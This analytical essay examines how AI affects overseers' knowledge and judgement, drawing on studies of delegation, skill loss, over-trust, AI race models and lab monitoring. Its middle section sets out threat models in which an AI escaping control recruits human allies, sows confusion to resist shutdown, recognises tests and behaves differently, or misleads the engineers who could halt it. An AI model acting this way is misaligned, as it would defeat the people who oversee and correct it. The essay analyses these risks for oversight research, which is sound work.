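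People can ask an AI system a question without relying on its answer. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use the term "AI delegation" only for cases where people base an important decision on AI output with little checking or thought of their own. Most of the studies they review asked people what they did or were willing to do, rather than observing real decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that nobody yet knows how common delegation is.

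If overseers come to depend on AI, they may lose the skill to judge what it tells them, even if every system is honest. Honest, accurate advice may erode that skill faster than bad advice, because people have less reason to check it. Practice can restore the skill, but it doesn't make systems honest, and a dishonest system may mislead even highly skilled overseers.

### How accurate advice could destroy shared knowledge

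*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this process mathematically. Each person in the model has to correctly judge both a general fact that matters to everyone and a fact about their own case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. Someone overseeing AI might need to know how AI systems tend to fail and whether a particular company's safeguards are good enough.

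People choose how much effort to put into learning, and each extra unit of effort costs them more than the last. Effort makes them better at judging their own case. It also adds a little to the community's general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. But each person's contribution is too small to make any difference to that person, so people ignore it when they decide how hard to work. Apart from a constant, what they consider is:

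reward for a little more effort = (chance of being right about the general fact) × (gain in the chance of being right about their own case)

Acemoglu and colleagues multiply the two terms because they assume that understanding a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. People therefore gain more from learning when their community already knows more.

In the model, AI advises people on individual cases. Suppose a person's own knowledge gives them a 68% chance of judging their case correctly, and AI advice raises it to 84%. By the model's formula, the advice cuts the reward for a little extra effort by 57%. Each person sensibly puts in less effort and still makes better decisions, but also produces less general knowledge for everyone else.

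General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so a community has to keep replacing it:

next period's uncertainty = 1 / (current precision + everyone's contributions) + change in the world

In the model, uncertainty is the variance of the community's error about the general fact, and precision is one divided by that variance. A judgement counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. If the variance is 1, the chance of being right is 68%. If changes in the world then added 0.25 to the variance each period and everyone stopped learning, that chance would fall to 38% after 12 periods.

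Whether people stop learning depends on how strongly they respond to a smaller reward. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward makes people reduce their effort by about a third. Below this value, shared knowledge settles at a positive level, although better AI advice lowers that level. Above it, a vicious circle becomes possible, in which scarce knowledge makes learning less rewarding, so people learn even less.

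The number 4 comes from how effort responds when shared knowledge has almost run out. Suppose the precision of that knowledge falls to a hundredth of its value. The effort needed to replace what goes out of date is proportional to the square of the precision, so it falls to a ten-thousandth. The chance of being right about the general fact is proportional to the square root of the precision, so the reward for effort falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual effort falls to a hundredth, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to a millionth, and knowledge disappears. With an elasticity of 4, it falls to a ten-thousandth, exactly the reduction in the effort needed.

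When the elasticity is above 4 and AI advice is only moderately accurate, a community keeps its general knowledge if it starts with more than a tipping-point amount, and loses it otherwise. More accurate advice raises the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, every community eventually loses its general knowledge, however much it started with. Excellent advice about individual cases is then useless, because nobody has the general knowledge needed to apply it.

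People in the model are therefore best off in the long run with AI advice of intermediate accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a policy that would achieve this by temporarily banning such advice, so that people rebuild their knowledge, and then permanently capping its accuracy. Sharing knowledge more widely also helps, but with diminishing returns. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the accuracy of AI advice that the community can tolerate by about the same amount.

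### Which assumptions matter

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical", and several of its assumptions fit AI oversight imperfectly. For instance, knowledge of a specific case can be useful even without general knowledge. A legislator who knows nothing about how AI systems fail can still respond sensibly to news that one has broken into another company's computers.

The model also assumes, more doubtfully, that general knowledge is only a by-product of people working on their own cases. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues weaken this link. If a 10% fall in effort on individual cases reduces contributions to general knowledge by only about 5%, collapse requires an elasticity above 8 instead of 4. If there is no link, the mechanism disappears. People in the model have no reason to contribute to general knowledge deliberately, but universities, government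 institutes and evaluators such as METR employ people to produce general knowledge about AI, so the link is probably weak.

The basic model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge of its own. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow it to contribute some, shared knowledge can still fall to a low level, but not to zero. They think AI's contribution is most reliable where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs. A computer can't check whether a new AI system will stay under human control, so AI may do less to replace human knowledge on this question than in mathematics.

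Finally, the result depends on how strongly overseers respond to incentives, which nobody seems to have measured. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that mandatory training in medicine guarantees a minimum of learning, and the same would be true for AI inspectors who had to pass exams. Journalists and legislators choose what to study and have many other demands on their time, so a strong response is more plausible for them.

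MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) mentions "suggestive evidence" for the model, including falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. But if someone had already answered most of the questions that people took to a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the world lost little knowledge.

The model matters to oversight even if shared knowledge never collapses. In its basic version, better AI reduces shared knowledge whatever the elasticity, and a regulator could become noticeably worse at questioning a developer long before that knowledge ran out.

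### Whether people lose skill

Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, is often harmless, as when people keep phone numbers in a list instead of memorizing them. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) warns that doing worse after losing a tool is not by itself evidence of lost ability. People who lose their glasses read less well, but their eyes haven't deteriorated. A fair test has to compare people who used AI with similar people who did not, while neither group is using AI.

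Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 problems with fractions, and a randomly chosen group could ask an AI model that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

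Part of that difference was probably an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They had dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with access to AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a separate test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in correct answers was smaller, at 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

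This is good evidence of a small effect, but the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The people without AI had also practised more before the final problems. Missing that practice would still matter for an inexperienced regulator. The implications for someone with 20 years of experience are less clear.

How people used the AI may have mattered more than whether they used it. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so the comparison shows only a correlation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly distinguishes using AI from letting it replace independent reasoning.

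Liu and colleagues describe most earlier evidence on lost skills as correlational or based on small samples. The study in which doctors became worse at detecting tumours without AI is correlational. It compared their results before and after AI arrived, so another change over the same months could have contributed.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, applies the worry to overseers. People learn to judge a system's work by doing that work themselves, but they do less of it as the system improves. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out. The piece recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots sometimes fly without the autopilot.

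The argument is weaker where checking work is much easier than doing it. For example, a reviewer can run a program that checks a proof without being able to find the proof themselves. Judging whether a developer has tested the right things is harder, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

### When people accept what AI tells them

An overseer who doesn't know whether a system is safe should usually say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this effect with 3,132 people. Participants answered obscure questions about films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model almost always got wrong.

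In one experiment, some participants also gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one:

| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

People became much more confident while getting far more answers wrong. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the payment before every question. Participants declined to answer 8% of the time with AI, compared with 41% without it. Advice that appeared automatically had much the same effect as advice people had asked for.

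The researchers picked questions that would defeat the model, so the fall in accuracy is not evidence about ordinary AI advice. Participants did not know how the questions were chosen, and their trust may have been a reasonable guess based on experience with better answers. But people also rarely admitted ignorance once a fluent answer was available, and that result does apply to oversight, because even an expert may have to say "I don't know" when asked whether a new model could escape human control.

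Shaw and Nave found something similar using reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Their term "cognitive surrender" means accepting AI's answers uncritically in place of one's own reasoning (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people rejected 42% of faulty advice when given incentives and feedback, up from 20%. Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon", not a full account of how people use AI in ordinary life.

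People may keep trusting an AI adviser that is always wrong if they never learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss hard questions with an AI assistant that had argued either only for correct answers or only for incorrect ones. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record later persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the one with the bad record. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

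Overseers of AI rarely get such feedback. A regulator who accepts an AI system's judgement that a safeguard is adequate may not find out for years whether it was right. Doctors and weather forecasters find out sooner when their advice was bad. The result of Jones and colleagues is therefore more worrying for AI oversight than for many other jobs. However, they tested people on questions about physics, probability and logic, and nobody's professional reputation was at stake.

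A wrong answer does limited harm if the person soon forgets it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe a more lasting form of dependence in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*. They consider a belief offloaded if a person holds it partly because of what an AI system told them, acts on it, and keeps holding it in other situations. An official might ask a chatbot whether a risk is serious, repeat the answer in a briefing, and still rely on it a year later when drafting a law.

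Their paper defines the idea but offers no data on how often it happens. The persuasion experiments described earlier give some reason for doubt, because most of the AI's effect on political opinions had faded after about ten months. But an official who consults the same system every week and has defended its answer in public may be slower to change their mind than someone who had one conversation for a survey.

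AI systems could also lead many people to make the same mistake. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to experiments in which AI improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. The regulator, court and newspaper in the earlier example would be more likely to fail together if they all consulted the same AI model, even if it made each slightly better informed. Using models from several developers would help only if those models made different mistakes.

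### AI systems that mislead

Nothing described so far requires an AI system to work against anyone. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) considered what might happen if AI systems became more persuasive than, say, 99% of people and spread without regulation. Machines could then hold most of a society's persuasive power, and people would increasingly believe what the machines told them. Those beliefs might serve the few people who run the systems, or whatever goals their training had rewarded. For example, people might come to believe things that made them more profitable customers.

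Burtell and Woodside thought the market would offer only partial protection. A company has good reason to stop its chatbot from saying obvious falsehoods, since customers would notice, but less reason to stop falsehoods they are unlikely to detect. A chatbot can also deceive people without anyone intending it. In 2022 Google's chatbot LaMDA convinced Blake Lemoine, an engineer who was testing it, that it was sentient, which Google had never wanted it to do.

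They also suggested that AI might persuade less well than people because it has no body language or experiences of its own, and because many people distrust new technology. Later experiments, in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters in text, make those handicaps look less important. But persuading better in conversation is still far from holding most of a society's persuasive power, since people also believe their families, their colleagues and what they see for themselves.

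If a few executives use obedient AI systems to shape everyone's beliefs, the danger is concentrated power. It becomes loss of control only if the beliefs serve the systems' own goals and people can no longer correct them.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made an argument in November 2026 that does not require AI to convince people of anything in particular. He made it while giving that year's Hinton Lectures, an annual series of public talks on AI safety in Toronto. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists the talk, on 10 November, as "Staying in control of self-improving AI".

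*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports an expert's warning that an AI system trying to escape human control could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then took drastic action to shut it down, the expert said, the system could "create confusion about what is happening". An ordinary person would not be able to tell whether the AI had caused the problem, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI.

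This could work because outsiders would have trouble telling the innocent explanation from the sinister one. A government that seizes a company's computers to stop a dangerous system does much the same thing as one that seizes them to gain power, and governments have misused emergencies before, so suspicion would be reasonable. A shutdown would probably also need help from engineers, judges and other countries' governments, any of whom might hold back while the facts were in dispute.

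Before a crisis began, if most people trusted some independent body to establish who was at fault, it would be harder for an AI system to create confusion than if they already disagreed about whom to believe. Christiano describes bad information as a tool of the AI system, but existing distrust would also be a risk factor in the sense used earlier.

Confusion might not protect the system, though, because someone who can't tell whether the AI or the company that owns it is to blame may want it switched off either way. Only people who suspect the government of abusing its power would have a clear reason to oppose a shutdown. Since most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, many might support a shutdown without being sure of the cause. Christiano offered no test of how people would react, and a convincing one would be hard to design.

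### Whether a capable system would need to mislead anyone

An AI system capable of confusing a whole society might also be capable of taking control without doing so. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover as a situation where AI systems "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Public opinion would make no difference once AI had that much power.

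Confusion therefore matters mainly in an earlier period, when a system can influence people but they could still stop it if they acted together. A system that is not yet powerful enough to act alone has the most to gain from human allies. Christiano thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. If he is right, this period could be short, and improving public understanding after it began would be too slow. More gradual progress would leave more time for confusion to do harm, but also for investigators to find out what is going on.

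The system might also need to mislead only a few people. If an engineer or executive who could halt it mistakenly believes that it is safe, the question of shutting it down may never reach the public. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers for the research organisation FAR.AI and found wide disagreement about how far persuasion could weaken control.

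Another objection, which fits most people's experience, is that current models seldom try to mislead the people who oversee them. The clearest cases from 2026 came from difficult tests under artificial conditions. But there is no good measure of how often it happens in ordinary use. Christiano also warned that AI systems can recognise tests and change their behaviour, so good test results may be too reassuring. A low average rate could still hide a problem, because a misaligned system would have the most reason to mislead people on questions about controlling it, which are a tiny share of what people ask.

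### Advice that improves judgement

AI advisers can also make overseers better at their work. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno stress that the effect of AI advice depends on what people would have done without it. A legislator with two assistants and a long technical report might otherwise rely on a lobbyist's summary. An AI system that explains the report and answers follow-up questions could easily be an improvement. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, too, people can be better off overall with moderately accurate advice, despite the loss of shared knowledge.

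Some AI systems could specialise in checking others. Burtell and Woodside suggested training one to spot deceptive language and warn the reader. The reader then has to trust the checker, which might share the weaknesses of the system it checks. METR's investigators faced a version of this problem with the model that helped them at OpenAI. A checker is easier to trust if it points to evidence a person can examine, such as a line in a log, than if it only gives a verdict.

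The experiments also suggest some easy precautions. Overseers could keep reasoning for themselves by writing down their own view before they ask an AI system, and they could ask it for explanations instead of conclusions. They could get the feedback that Jones and colleagues found important by occasionally asking about past cases where they already know the answer. That would expose an adviser that was merely unreliable, but a system that could recognise a test might answer the old cases honestly and mislead them about a new one.

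## When better information makes a race more dangerous

Accurate information may make AI less safe when rivals are racing, contrary to what the case against a degraded information ecosystem assumes. A company that learns a competitor is only weeks behind might try to stay ahead by cutting short safety tests it would otherwise have finished. Governments competing for a military advantage could do the same. Better information would then make losing control more likely.

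### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

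A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care which team wins and have no reason to cut corners. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. For each condition they found the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own. In the formulas below, n is the number of teams, x is the winner's capability, Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second-best team, and k is e(n − 1) + 1.

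| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader has to consider what the second team would do. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

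### An example with two teams

Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but if it won, it would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall slightly, to 49%.

If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. Against a rival that follows the same rule, a team with capability x and safety level s wins with probability x − s. Its chance of winning safely is s(x − s), which is greatest when s is half of x. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks, because they know they would probably lose otherwise.

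If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster then depends on how close the two teams are:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither known | Own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 1.9 and 0.4 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

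Two strong, evenly matched teams are fairly safe as long as each knows only that it is strong. Once they learn how close they are, each can win by being slightly more reckless than the other, so both give up almost all their safety. A team that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, but in this example that benefit is smaller than the harm from close races. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm caused by true information.

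More information does not always mean more danger, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, so their summary is too simple. If e is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the risk is 0% when teams know nobody's capability, 56% when they know only their own, and 42% when they also know their rival's. The number of teams also matters. With five teams in the original example, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%, so knowing about rivals makes almost no difference.

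Nobody can bring about the safest condition, in which teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to reality in 2013, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Developers now have test results for their own models, so the practical question is how much they should know about one another.

### Races that luck can decide

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is worth a lot. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two competing states, a state with score a beats one with score b with this probability:

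P(win) = exp(ma) / (exp(ma) + exp(mb))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning. If m is 50, the same lead gives a 99% chance. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting safety gives a state a bigger advantage. It also determines whether the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, this openness was safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so even close rivals gain little from cutting safety and openness does less harm. Openness also stops weak states from taking risks in a race they have little hope of winning.

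The harm from openness can be small even in a decisive race. At the same enmity and range of capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether or not the two sides know each other's capabilities. Openness does much more harm if capabilities vary widely, raising the risk from 8% to 23% when they range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 1.

Nobody knows the value of m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that it is hard to measure. They suggest that states will see a race as more decisive when they feel sure they know how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was hurrying to build a bomb in secret. This fits the theory, but the United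 States had also entered the war by then, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

The rivals' choices depend on how decisive they believe the race to be. If companies or governments wrongly believe that a slightly better model will bring lasting dominance, they will take risks that the real prize doesn't justify. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warned against hype about rapid, certain progress. Their example was excitement about language models, which now looks like a poor choice because progress was in fact rapid. But fast progress doesn't show that a small lead is decisive, since a rival may catch up just as fast.

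### Why a warning might not slow a race

These models leave out news about the danger itself. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals might not slow down if they learned that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, because it would hurt each of them just as much if another rival caused it.

In Tan's model, two states are close to being able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Success brings a prize worth V, and the chance that the AGI is safe is π. The state that deploys first is the leader, and deploying lowers its payoff by I. The other state, the follower, gets a share S of the prize, and Tan expects S to be close to zero. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by D.

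leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 30, π is 0.8, D is 100, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing. The leader's payoff is 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the follower's is −20. Both states would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would be 14 better off leading than following. If a warning convinces them that D is really 200, the payoffs fall to −26 and −40, but leading is still better by 14.

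With the original numbers, a state will deploy if V is above 12.5, even though it can expect to benefit only if V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end to 62.5, so a worse disaster enlarges the range in which states act against their own interests. Tan concludes that a warning shot, such as a limited disaster, would not slow a race by itself. It would have to lead to new rules, such as making developers post a large deposit that they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate.

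This result holds only if the prize goes mostly to the winner, since two states that expected equal shares would gain nothing by going first. The warning must also be about how bad a disaster would be, because a change in the disaster's probability does not cancel out. If a warning lowers π from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize value at which states deploy doubles from 12.5 to 25. That would stop a race for a prize worth 20, but not for one worth 30.

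Both sides must also be equally safe. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. With D at 100, each side's preference for leading rises from 14 to 34, because it thinks it is protecting the world from a more careless rival. A warning that doubles D raises the preference to 54, which speeds up the race. At most one side can be the safer one, so a trustworthy comparison of their safeguards would remove this extra motive from at least one of them.

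The most important assumption is that if one side holds back, the other will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which rivals choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, so the size of the disaster does matter. Companies sometimes pause after an incident, which is easier to explain if they aren't certain that a rival will immediately take advantage.

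### The missile gap

Rivals can also race because they believe something false. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in ICBMs, and they called this lead the "missile gap".

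The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the early American projections of Soviet strength, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists those made in 1960. The revised figures of September 1961 come from an intelligence estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Some of these figures are for missiles and others are for launchers.

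| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Estimated Soviet ICBMs | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | CIA 100, Air Force 500 | 2 at the end of the year |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 1961 | Joint estimate 10–25, Air Force about 50 | 4 |

The missile gap was in America's favour. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 ICBMs by the time it discovered the mistake in 1961.

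Analysts had very little evidence. In the August 1960 estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site, yet they projected between 200 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence that few existed, and that his colleagues were wrong to dismiss it. But spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that the Air Force could always argue that the missiles were somewhere else.

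Overestimating the Soviet threat helped the Air Force justify a bigger budget and helped John F. Kennedy attack the Republican government's record in the 1960 presidential election. This doesn't mean they were lying. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force misread the data but wasn't trying to mislead anybody.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did mean to mislead people. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the bluff backfired. Khrushchev hoped the Americans would give up a race they seemed to be losing, but they hurried to catch up.

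It is less clear how much of the American build-up the false numbers caused. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the agency's estimates contributed to the scare but puts more weight on the shock of real Soviet advances. The United States also kept building for years after it learned the truth. McNamara's 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence* counted 1,000 launchers for the Minuteman missile alone. The mistake may help explain why the build-up began in such a hurry, but not why it continued.

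The false belief had fed an arms race, but correcting it carried a risk too. In October 1961 an American official announced publicly that the United States was well ahead. Some historians think this was one reason Khrushchev took the gamble of secretly sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba the following year, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

Beliefs about foreign AI can be wrong in the same ways. Officials may have to guess how advanced a secret project is, and companies that want government support have reason to describe their foreign rivals as close behind. Paid posts from Build American AI about staying ahead of China could add to the pressure if they exaggerate how close the race is.

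### Checking that a rival has held back

Under Tan's numbers, trustworthy information could also give a state reason to hold back. Suppose both states promise not to deploy, and each gets 0 if both keep the promise. A state that keeps its promise while the other cheats becomes the follower and gets −20, and a state that breaks its promise and leads gets −6. Holding back is therefore better if the chance the rival will cheat is below 30%.

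Now suppose a warning doubles D to 200. A state loses 40 if it is cheated and 26 if it deploys, so it should hold back as long as the chance of cheating is below 65%. In Tan's model, the warning had no effect because the rival was certain to deploy. If each side has some reason to trust the other, the same warning can lead them to hold back instead of racing.

Verification, which means checking that a rival is keeping an agreement, could give the two sides that reason. President Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each country inspect the other from the air. The NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, written by an analyst who worked on the missile estimates, describes the proposal's purpose as preventing surprise build-ups and costly arms races. The Soviet Union refused, but satellites soon made much of this inspection possible without its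 consent. When the two countries agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, they relied on satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

AI is harder to check. A satellite photo of a data centre can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or serving customers. Tan suggests monitoring the computing hardware, along with independent safety audits. Even a willing company may limit such checks. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped the check on how it divided its computing power, and a rival would want to make a similar check.

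Verification can also backfire late in a race. Tan argues that early on, proof that a rival is years behind lets the leader slow down and work on safety. But if a state learns that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out its own unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy before the expected benefits to both states together outweighed the risks.

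*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes another kind of bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Such a deal can sometimes be self-enforcing, because the laggard would lose access to the discoveries if it cheated, but the leader still needs a way to detect cheating.

### What to tell rivals and what to tell regulators

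In the race models, rivals have a reason to hide how capable they are, but not how dangerous their systems are. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows exactly how much risk it adds by cutting safety. Real developers don't know this, and one that underestimates the risk will take too much of it. Evidence about how AI systems fail can correct that mistake. Sharing safety techniques should also help if the techniques let every developer reach the same level of safety with less delay.

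Detailed information about capabilities is more likely to do harm, especially when the leaders are close and a small advantage could decide the race. Publishing the methods behind a powerful model is riskier still, because it can turn a distant competitor into a close one. Exaggerated claims about a rival's progress have no benefit to weigh against their harm. They can make a weak rival look close or a close one look unbeatable, and they make it harder for everyone to recognise when it would be safe to slow down.

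A single finding can belong to both categories. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was useful to regulators, but it also gave competitors reason to think they might be falling behind. The race models therefore lend some support to Anthropic's public redactions, but not to withholding the same details from legislators who would read them in confidence.

This weakens the general claim that an information ecosystem becomes safer as more true claims reach more people. It does little to weaken premise 2, which is about regulators, courts and others outside the race. They can use information about capabilities to demand better safeguards without being tempted to give up their own. An inspector trusted by two rival companies could also confirm that each was keeping to an agreed limit, without telling either how good the other's models were.

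## Whether outside pressure changes how AI is controlled

Premise 3 is that outside correction makes AI more likely to stay under human control. If developers would run their systems the same way regardless of what outsiders knew, Premises 1 and 2 could still describe serious damage to democracy, but that damage would not make losing control of AI more likely.

### The case that control is decided inside laboratories

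Engineers do most of the work of controlling AI systems, and they do it faster than any outsider could. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company introduced that summer. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on rules OpenAI published in November, adds that the company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

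The company also makes slower decisions internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal group recommends safeguards. Company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

AI may also advance faster than lawmakers can respond. California's SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, and its weaker successor, SB 53, took effect almost two years later. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 100-fold during a two-year campaign for a law.

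A well-informed public could also demand the wrong thing. Germans knew that reactors at Fukushima in Japan had melted down in 2011, and their government responded by closing eight German reactors within months and planning to close the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the resulting air pollution, mostly from burning more coal, was killing about 1,100 people a year. Voters who understand that AI is dangerous might similarly conclude that their country has to build it first. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

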